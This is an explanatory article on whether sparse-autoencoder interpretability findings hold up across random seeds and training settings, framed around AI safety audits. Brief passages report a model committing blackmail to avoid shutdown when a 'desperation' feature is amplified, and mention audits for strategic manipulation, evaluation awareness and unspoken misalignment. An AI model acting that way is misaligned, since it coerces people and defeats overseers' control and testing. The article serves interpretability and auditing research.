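# Sensitivity of interpretability findings to random seeds and hyperparameters

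## What are sparse autoencoders, and why would an auditor use one?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. One of its most widely used tools for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers interpret these directions as concepts, such as a city or an attempt to deceive. But an SAE's training starts from random numbers and depends on settings that people choose, so two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different lists. This is a practical problem for auditors, who examine a model, often before its release, for dangerous knowledge, hidden objectives and other things that ordinary testing may miss.

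### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, typically thousands of numbers long. These numbers are the model's activations. They encode what the model has computed so far about the token and its context, but people can't read that information directly from the numbers.

The neuron, a single component of a layer whose activation is one number, is the natural unit to start from, but early results were discouraging. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) retells the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept lies along a direction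 that runs across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in several unrelated directions. This works because only a few concepts are present at any one token. Researchers began using SAEs to recover those directions.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field misread its early examples. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One of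 their neurons fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the token "John" both times. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The question is still open. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and found that larger models need more neurons per token, with about a twentyfold increase from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. The answer matters for repeatability because neurons come with the model, while an SAE must be trained separately.

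### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

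The matrices W and the offsets b are what training adjusts, and σ is a function that sets most latent values to zero. There are more latents than numbers in x, often many times more. Each column of W_dec is one direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. A latent is one entry of the dictionary along with the encoder weights that determine when it is active; a feature is the concept or pattern that people take the latent to stand for. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

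L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first part is the reconstruction error. In the second part, S(f) measures how active the latents are, commonly as the sum of their values (the L1 penalty), and λ sets how strongly that activity is penalized.

As a toy example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and a₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder's weights are these same directions, the offsets are zero, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For x = (3, 0.5), the encoder computes 3, −1.4 and −2.2 before applying ReLU, so f = (3, 0, 0) and only latent 1 is active. The reconstruction is (3, 0), and the squared error is 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.55.

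Another encoder could describe the same vector exactly, as 3.375 a₁ + 0.625 a₂. The error is then zero and the latent values add up to 4. At λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.40, which is lower than the loss for the first encoder's description. At λ = 0.5 the loss is 2.00, which is higher than the first encoder's 1.75. Whether latent 2 counts as present in the vector therefore depends on the value of λ that somebody chose.

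The toy example also shows why sparsity matters. Three directions fit into two dimensions only as long as their concepts rarely occur together. If concepts 1 and 2 occur together, each at strength 2, the activation is (0.8, 1.6), and the original encoder returns 0.8 for each instead of 2.

### Choices before training

The random seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. No one has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so the choice is arbitrary. The other choices are hyperparameters in a broad sense, and people have reasons for them, though seldom decisive ones.

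Dictionary size is the most visible hyperparameter. For Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, for example, researchers can choose between published dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

Sparse autoencoders also differ in their sparsity rule. The first was an L1 penalty with ReLU. Because the penalty grows with each latent's value, training pulls latent values below their proper size. (In the toy case with latent 1 alone and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at 2.95, not 3.) Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed this in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by determining separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values at each token. BatchTopK applies the count to a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token as long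 as the average is k. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

Whoever trains an SAE must also choose which layer to take activations from and what text to run through the model. An SAE trained on web pages may have few latents for what goes on in a chat. The unit of data is usually the token, but the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. In one test, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 with no 9 in it, and answered 95. The token-level SAE's strongest latents concerned arithmetic and digits, while the turn-level SAE's strongest latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An auditor looking for mistakes or dishonesty would get different leads from the two SAEs.

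### How a latent gets its label

A trained dictionary doesn't come with descriptions of its latents. People cannot label millions of latents by hand, so they use a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens emphasised and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. The model described one latent as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", adding that these often indicate a return. The explanations cost about $200 per million latents.

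Labels need checking because a language model will produce a plausible phrase for almost anything. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier. They give a scorer model the label and a mixture of snippets, and test whether it can identify which snippets activate the latent ("detection") or whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it ("fuzzing"). A label that does well on fuzzing but poorly on detection probably describes the right word without the context the latent depends on.

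Two teams could publish different descriptions of the same dictionary, because the labels depend on which snippets the explainer sees and which corpus they come from. When the explainer saw only the snippets with the strongest activations, its labels were precise but didn't cover the weaker cases. Drawing snippets evenly from every range of activation strength could make the labels too broad to be informative. In the 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the latents never fired on one corpus cut into short passages, compared with only 1 percent on another corpus that was closer to the SAE's training data.

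Labels of this kind also describe the text that activates a latent, which may not be what the latent does. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a related kind of dictionary. Two features both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. When asked for the color of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing one of the features changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature did matter when the question asked for green's hexadecimal color code.

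### The hope of a complete list

Auditors have two reasons to use an SAE. First, what a model writes is becoming a poorer guide to its computation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Second, an auditor can use an SAE without knowing what to look for. The main alternative, a linear probe, is a classifier trained on labelled examples of a property the auditor already has in mind, such as harmful requests. An SAE is trained without such examples, so its latents can reveal something the auditor had not thought of.

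The original, broader ambition was to list all of a model's features, label them and check the list for signs of danger. This seemed possible by 2024, when researchers had trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case for interpretability in general, writing that looking inside models might let people systematically block all jailbreaks and "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". Song and colleagues describe the research version of this ambition as the search for a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and made of units that do not break down further.

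An audit that searches an SAE's list of latents depends on that uniqueness most when it reports that a feature is absent, which is what a safety check of this kind would mostly have to report. If an auditor finds a latent that fires on instructions for building a weapon, and confirms that it affects the model's answers, the finding stands even if another dictionary has no such latent. But if the auditor finds no such latent and reports that the model has no feature for weapon-building, the report may be wrong. If a second training run would have produced the latent, its absence was a fact about the first SAE rather than the model.

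### What laboratories do with dictionaries now

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and wrote that it was unclear to them whether a set of "true concepts" in a model even exists. Their main experiment was on detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts disguised by a type of jailbreak that was not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A classifier using a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the raw activations, which suggests that the SAE had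 lost some relevant information.

Smith and colleagues did find SAEs helpful for exploring puzzling failures and noticing flaws in their datasets. The advantage is uncertain, though, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on dataset flaws with simple methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the DeepMind team regretted judging its SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity instead of testing them on tasks.

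Anthropic has kept using SAEs alongside other tools. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the "practical tools" of the alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of that model's card, the company trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network and worked with latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The output is hard to review because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax. SAEs also compete with newer tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to put activations directly into sentences, and used the result in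 the Opus 4.6 audit.

In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explicitly describes the change of direction. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it moved toward work likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of specific incidents. Neither laboratory now treats the complete list as its main goal. Both still want dictionaries to provide a few trustworthy latents for a particular investigation, a more modest goal that may also be easier to reproduce.

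### Four levels of agreement

Suppose that two auditors examine the same model and each trains an SAE. Whether their results "agree" depends on what one compares.

The strictest comparison is between the dictionaries themselves. Song and colleagues count two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering and rescaling the latents of one gives the other. Real dictionaries fall well short of this. In some measurements, runs that differed only in their seed shared about 30 percent of their latents.

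An auditor may care about a single feature, such as one labelled "avoiding suspicion". Two dictionaries can share that feature or differ on it, whether or not most of their other entries match.

Even when both auditors have the latent, they may still disagree about its label or effect. In an experiment from Anthropic's May update, researchers amplified each of several features related to "desperation", with similar-looking descriptions, in a scenario where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. One feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit the blackmail, while the others had no effect. An auditor who picked a feature by its label could easily have tested one of the others and concluded that desperation played no part.

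The last step is the verdict, the conclusion that the audit reports. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes numerical verdicts in the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each test transcript, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and acted on that. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or higher. Two auditors could reach that figure using quite different latents, or report different figures from the same latents if one judge tends to give a 5 where the other gives a 6. Even a verdict they share can be wrong. Song and colleagues caution that highly consistent dictionaries can still yield explanations that are plausible but unfaithful to the model.

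## How much does a dictionary change when only the random seed changes?

If two SAEs are trained with different seeds but on the same model and layer, with the same settings and the same text in the same order, any difference between their dictionaries comes from the starting weights. Researchers who have made this comparison report that the dictionaries share anywhere from under 2 percent to over 90 percent of their latents. Some of that range reflects real differences between SAEs, and some comes from how researchers count shared latents.

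### Pairing latents that have no order

Latent 12 in one dictionary has no special connection with latent 12 in another, because reordering an SAE's latents, together with their encoder weights and directions, doesn't change what the SAE computes. Comparing two dictionaries therefore has to start with matching their latents.

The usual method is to compute the cosine similarity between every direction in the first dictionary and every direction in the second, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Paulo and Belrose (2026) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With 32,768 latents, there are too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. EleutherAI, the research group where both of them work, reported that matching a pair of dictionaries with 131,000 latents still took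 eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

A case with three latents on each side shows how it works. Suppose the directions in dictionary A and dictionary B have these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| a₂ | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| a₃ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Of the six possible pairings, the best matches a₁ with b₂, a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₁, for a total of 2.30. The second best matches a₁ with b₃, a₂ with b₂ and a₃ with b₁, for a total of 1.90. The closest direction to a₂ is b₂, at 0.80, but b₂ can have only one partner and is matched with a₁ in the best pairing, so a₂ is matched with b₃, at 0.45.

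Paulo and Belrose also run a second matching, on the latents' encoder weights. Say it produces the same three pairs, with cosines of 0.88 for a₁, 0.40 for a₂ and 0.62 for a₃. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair the same two latents and both cosines reach 0.7. Only a₁ passes, so the overlap is one in three. Other measures give different results for the same two dictionaries. Without the encoder condition, a₃ also passes and the overlap is two in three. If latents may also share a partner, a₂ can be matched with b₂ and the overlap is complete. The mean cosine from the first matching, which needs no threshold, is 0.77.

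The threshold of 0.7 is a defensible convention. Matched pairs fall into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of latents with little in common. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes more than 99 percent of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The threshold is also far above the average absolute cosine similarity between two random directions, which is about 0.035 in 512 dimensions, according to Jedryszek and Crook (2026) in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*.

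Matched latents with higher cosine similarity tend to have more similar labels. Song and colleagues used a language model to label matched latents from two dictionaries and rate how similar each pair's labels were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.2 averaged about 2. In one of the closest pairs, both latents responded to the word "births" in Wikipedia category tags.

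### How much two dictionaries share

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the sixth MLP (the part of a layer that contains its neurons) of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of them shared 42 percent of their latents. EleutherAI's earlier write-up gave 53 percent for the same layer, dictionary size and amount of text, under the same matching rule, so the figure should be treated as uncertain by about ten points. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, the overlap was 30 percent with 131,000 latents.

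Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that keeps falling towards zero. Some latents may therefore not reappear in any practical number of reruns.

Many of the latents found in only one dictionary have poor labels, but not all do. One in the first dictionary fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The algorithm paired it, at a cosine of 0.10, with a latent in the second dictionary that fired on odd characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second dictionary would have had no hint of the legal feature.

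Overlap falls as dictionaries grow and as more latents are active at once. For very small dictionaries, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match of 93.3 percent between five SAEs with 15 latents each, trained on a reasoning model. At least one pair of runs matched as low as 80 percent, though each latent accounts for almost seven percentage points in a dictionary of this size.

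Model size is a less reliable guide to overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaner models, but Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, found little in a 14.5-million-parameter model of hospital records. Their dictionaries had 3,072 latents, and 21 percent of features reappeared across three seeds. They suggest that the model's small scale and narrow vocabulary explain the low overlap, whereas in language models smaller scale went with more overlap. They therefore say readers should treat the individual features in their case studies as illustrations, including a latent for raised troponin (a sign of heart damage) that was their best single predictor of death.

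### How often a single feature comes back

An overlap percentage describes a whole dictionary, but an auditor usually wants to know whether a particular latent is dependable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training the same SAE 96 times. Their main set-up was a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, trained on activations from the residual stream at the seventh layer of GPT-2. The residual stream is the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. All 96 runs used the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

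For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Dividing that count by 95 gives the latent's estimated reappearance probability. They call a latent stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 (91 or more dictionaries) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer).

Mean stability was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Roughly half were stable, a tenth were unstable, and the rest were spread between. A feature's record over many runs is therefore much more informative than the average. An auditor who found a latent in two dictionaries would still not know which group it belonged to, because a feature with a 50% chance of reappearing often passes a single check.

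The same team repeated the measurement for several kinds of SAE at the same dictionary size. One of these, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
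| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. In the TopK rows, SAEs with more active latents have higher explained variance but lower stability.

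A mean reappearance probability of 0.75 is also an overlap figure, because it means a randomly chosen latent has a 75 percent chance of having a counterpart in another randomly chosen dictionary. Paulo and Belrose got 42 percent, but their dictionaries were twice as large and came from a different model and a different part of the layer. They also required the encoder weights to match, which Gerasimov and colleagues did not.

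Requiring the encoder to match too can change the result a great deal. Jedryszek and Crook applied both rules to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. With common training defaults, 48 percent of latents had a close counterpart by direction alone, and 1.7 percent passed the stricter rule with the encoder included. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, an even smaller language model, the figures were below 10 percent and below 2 percent. The choice of rule can't explain all of the difference between results, though, because even the looser Pythia figure is far below 75 percent, and those dictionaries were the same size as the ones on GPT-2.

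The encoder condition is a proxy for whether two matched latents are active on the same inputs, which an auditor would care about more. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured this directly by comparing dictionaries for CLIP, a model that links images and text. For a type of dictionary called MP-SAE, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.69, but the correlation between the matched latents' activations across inputs was only 0.28. Pairing latents by when they were active, instead of by direction, barely changed the correlation.

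A shared direction is, by itself, fairly weak evidence that two latents are the same feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares latents entirely by their activations, pairing them by the average product of their values across a text. In image models, Li (2026) found in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the output as removing its match for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the set-up.

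### Common features are steadier than rare ones

Song and colleagues prefer a score without a threshold. Given the Hungarian pairing, in which latent i of one dictionary goes with latent π(i) of the other, they take the mean of the matched cosines, ignoring sign:

score = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

Two dictionaries that differ only in the order and scale of their latents score 1. Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens, and the TopK dictionaries scored highest, at 0.82. TopK also scored highest on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, with 0.79 at 65,536 latents. They present these scores as a reply to the pessimism that followed the 30 percent figure, but the two results are closer than they look. In one of their TopK comparisons on Pythia, about 83 percent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, roughly in line with the 75 percent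 that Gerasimov and colleagues found at 0.7 for dictionaries of the same size.

The average hides a gradient. Song and colleagues sorted the matched latents in that comparison by how often they were active, taking the lower of the two rates for each pair:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
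| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features in GPT-2 were active more often than unstable ones, on an average of 0.44 percent of tokens compared with 0.18 percent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives theoretical support for this tendency, proving that for well-behaved data, a dictionary too small to hold every feature can still recover the most prevalent ones.

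How often a latent fires only roughly predicts how well it matches across dictionaries. In the table's rarest group, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.28, so some rare latents matched very well and others hardly at all. Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight of the other dictionaries, but many latents without counterparts fired more often than the average well-matched one.

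Stable and unstable features also differ in what they respond to. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write labels for both. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the labels for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unstable labels and 32 percent of the stable ones. Typical unstable features fired on words beginning with "Tro" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on phrases of purpose such as "so as to". Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

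That is mildly reassuring for an auditor, who is unlikely to need a feature for words beginning with "Tro". But the features an auditor does look for, such as one for planning to deceive a supervisor, may well be rare in the web text most SAEs are trained on. Song and colleagues also worry that features for minority groups and less common languages could vary more between runs, and so be dropped from analyses that keep only the consistent features.

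### Are ReLU dictionaries steadier than TopK dictionaries?

The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most stable across seeds. In the table from Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are by far the most stable. Paulo and Belrose reached the same conclusion, also on GPT-2, and it held when they controlled for the number of active latents. It also fits older results. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, even though the seed also changed which text the SAE saw.

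Song and colleagues found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, their ReLU dictionaries scored 0.47, the lowest of the seven types, while TopK scored 0.82. On Gemma 2 2B, ReLU scored 0.57 and TopK 0.79.

Different metrics may explain part of the gap but not all of it, since Song and colleagues average cosines while the others count matches above a threshold. With 62 active latents, 81 percent of the ReLU features on GPT-2 were stable, meaning that each had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95 percent of the other runs. Even if all the remaining cosines were zero, the mean would be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54. The ReLU dictionaries on Pythia scored 0.47, so the two sets of dictionaries differ in quality by either metric.

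Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a counterpart, which could make a dictionary with many near-duplicates look more reproducible than it is. When they instead used Hungarian matching, which pairs latents one to one, the two methods' sets of matched features were about 98 percent the same. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference between the two methods, though they tested this on TopK dictionaries.

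The choice of threshold is less of a concern. Gerasimov and colleagues recomputed the shares for each type of SAE at different thresholds. Stricter thresholds lowered stability for every type, but the ranking stayed the same, with ReLU first, then JumpReLU, then TopK and BatchTopK together at the bottom. The score that Song and colleagues use has no threshold.

Tuning explains some of the strong TopK result. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent one. For TopK on Pythia, that was 20 active latents per token, the lowest number they tried. Fewer active latents also meant more stable features on GPT-2, but the gain was moderate. Going from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50 to 62 percent, still well short of ReLU. Tuning can't easily explain why ReLU did so badly on Pythia, because Song and colleagues tuned it the same way. However,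 the best L1 penalty was the largest of the six they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations less well at a given sparsity, but this does not fully explain their greater stability, judging by a rough comparison from the GPT-2 table. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and a TopK SAE with 32 have nearly equal explained variance, at 0.856 and 0.862. The ReLU SAE still has more stable features (76 percent, compared with 62 percent) and far fewer unstable ones (0.6 percent, compared with 5.3 percent). However, it needs nearly three times as many active latents to reach a similar explained variance, which makes its output harder for a person to read.

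Dead latents, which never fire, are the best remaining explanation. Song and colleagues found many more of them in their ReLU dictionaries than in their TopK dictionaries. The ReLU similarity scores also cluster near zero, as one would expect if training had left many latents unused. If the working ReLU latents matched as well as the TopK ones, at 0.82, and dead latents scored zero, about 43 percent of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.47. That share is high, but some SAEs do reach it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives dead latents, which may be why their ReLU dictionaries scored so much higher.

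This idea has been tested directly only for TopK. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with 256 active latents, 69.3 percent of the dictionary was dead and only 3.4 percent of features were stable across seeds. Excluding the dead latents raised stability to about 16 percent, compared with about 64 percent for a dictionary with 64 active latents. Dead latents had therefore lowered the figure almost fivefold but accounted for only a small part of the gap. Something similar could be true of ReLU. Scoring only the live latents in the dictionaries that scored 0.47 would largely settle the question.

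The choice of language model may also matter. Both teams that found ReLU steadier made the comparison on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. None of the three compared ReLU with TopK on both GPT-2 and Pythia. In Song and colleagues' results, JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, so a ranking from one model may not hold on another.

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect TopK to do better, and they report an experiment on artificial data in which TopK dictionaries recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU. But every artificial example had exactly the same number of active features, and the researchers gave the TopK SAE that number in advance. Nobody knows this number for a real language model, where it probably varies from token to token.

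The case for ReLU is good on GPT-2, where two teams agree and most of the obvious objections have been answered. The only direct comparison on other models favours TopK, but dead latents may explain that result.

### What chance alone would produce

A mean cosine of 0.47 may reflect less agreement than it seems to, because even a random dictionary would score above zero. With thousands of directions to choose from, the nearest one is always somewhat close. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu calculated this baseline from the statistics of the largest value among many random draws, and the formula matched simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03 percent.

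The best-match cosine expected by chance can be surprisingly high. Liu trained TopK SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Their average best-match cosine reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value of about 0.30. The random value is lower in larger models because random directions have more dimensions to spread out in. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value with enough training. A rough calculation gives a random value of about 0.15 for dictionaries of the size that Song and colleagues used on Pythia-160M, so even their ReLU score of 0.47 is well above chance.

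Dictionaries trained only briefly may be no more similar across seeds than the random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes runs with limited compute in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5 percent of that baseline. With longer training, the directions began to agree across seeds, followed later by agreement about when latents were active. Stopping training when the loss flattened would have produced a dictionary that reconstructed activations well but contained almost nothing a second run would reproduce.

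Liu also found that high similarity between seeds can be temporary, so the score depends on when it is measured. Some training recipes restart dead latents from new directions. In the arithmetic network, these restarts raised similarity to 0.888 by the tenth pass through the data, but it then fell below the level of runs without restarts.

Randomness is a useful control for other scores too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which some of the weights stayed at or near their random starting values. It reports that the partly random SAEs scored nearly as well on how interpretable their latents were (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well a few latents could predict a property of the text (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on a test of editing the model's behaviour.

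As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on a GPT-2 that still had its random initial weights. Many of the resulting latents got labels with high detection scores, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply at a wide range of thresholds. Comparing seeds can therefore identify a meaningless dictionary even when its automatic labels score well.

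Comparing dictionaries across seeds is informative only if the seeds are different. Two SAEs that start from the same random directions, and hardly move them during training, will agree almost perfectly without having learned anything in common. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and reported good matches. Their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. An auditor who used two dictionaries from such a collection to check each other could likewise mistake the effect of a shared seed for independent agreement.

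## Why do two training runs on the same data find different features?

Training starts from random weights and lowers an SAE's loss in small steps. The loss surface isn't convex, so where training starts can affect where it ends. On a convex surface, which is shaped like a single bowl, the starting point would matter little because every downhill path would lead to the same lowest level. Even an SAE with only two latents has a non-convex loss surface.

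Suppose every activation is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and ignore the sparsity penalty. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs both perfectly, and so does the same SAE with its latents swapped. Averaging these two sets of weights gives two identical latents, each with encoder weights and decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), which together reconstruct (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5). The loss is therefore not convex, because the point halfway between two perfect solutions of a convex loss would also be perfect.

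Swapped latents are harmless because matching undoes the swap, but training can also stop at points on the loss surface where the features are wrong. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same two activations. One latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and direction (0.5, 0.5), so it fires for both activations, and the other latent never fires. The squared errors add up to a loss of 1. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce this loss, and the latent that never fires gets no training signal, so the SAE is stuck even though a loss of 0 is possible.

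It could also get stuck with other features. The errors again add up to 1 if the working latent's encoder weights and direction are both (0.96, 0.28) or both (0.28, 0.96). Those two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.54, so they would count as different features under the usual threshold of 0.7. Their losses are identical, and the starting weights determine which one a run finds.

Reviving dead latents would keep training from getting stuck in this way, but Gerasimov and colleagues did that in their GPT-2 dictionaries and about a tenth of the features were still unstable. As in the example, disagreements between real dictionaries have little effect on reconstruction. Removing unstable features from the GPT-2 dictionaries harmed reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. In image models, Li examined features whose removal had nearly the same effect as removing their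 matches in all the other seeds. On most SAEs, those features accounted for more of the reconstruction than random sets of the same size.

Better optimisation would fix this only if there is one best dictionary to find.

### When a sparse code has only one answer

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, studied this problem for sparse codes in general. They assumed that every data vector is a weighted sum of at most k directions from a true dictionary A, and asked whether any other dictionary that also rebuilds every vector exactly from at most k of its own directions must be the same as A.

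The data can determine a dictionary's directions when each data point combines only k of them. With k = 1, the data lie on separate lines through the origin, one for each direction, and any dictionary that uses one direction at a time must contain those same lines. With k = 2, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of directions. Enough points on each plane determine the planes, and each direction is the line where its planes meet.

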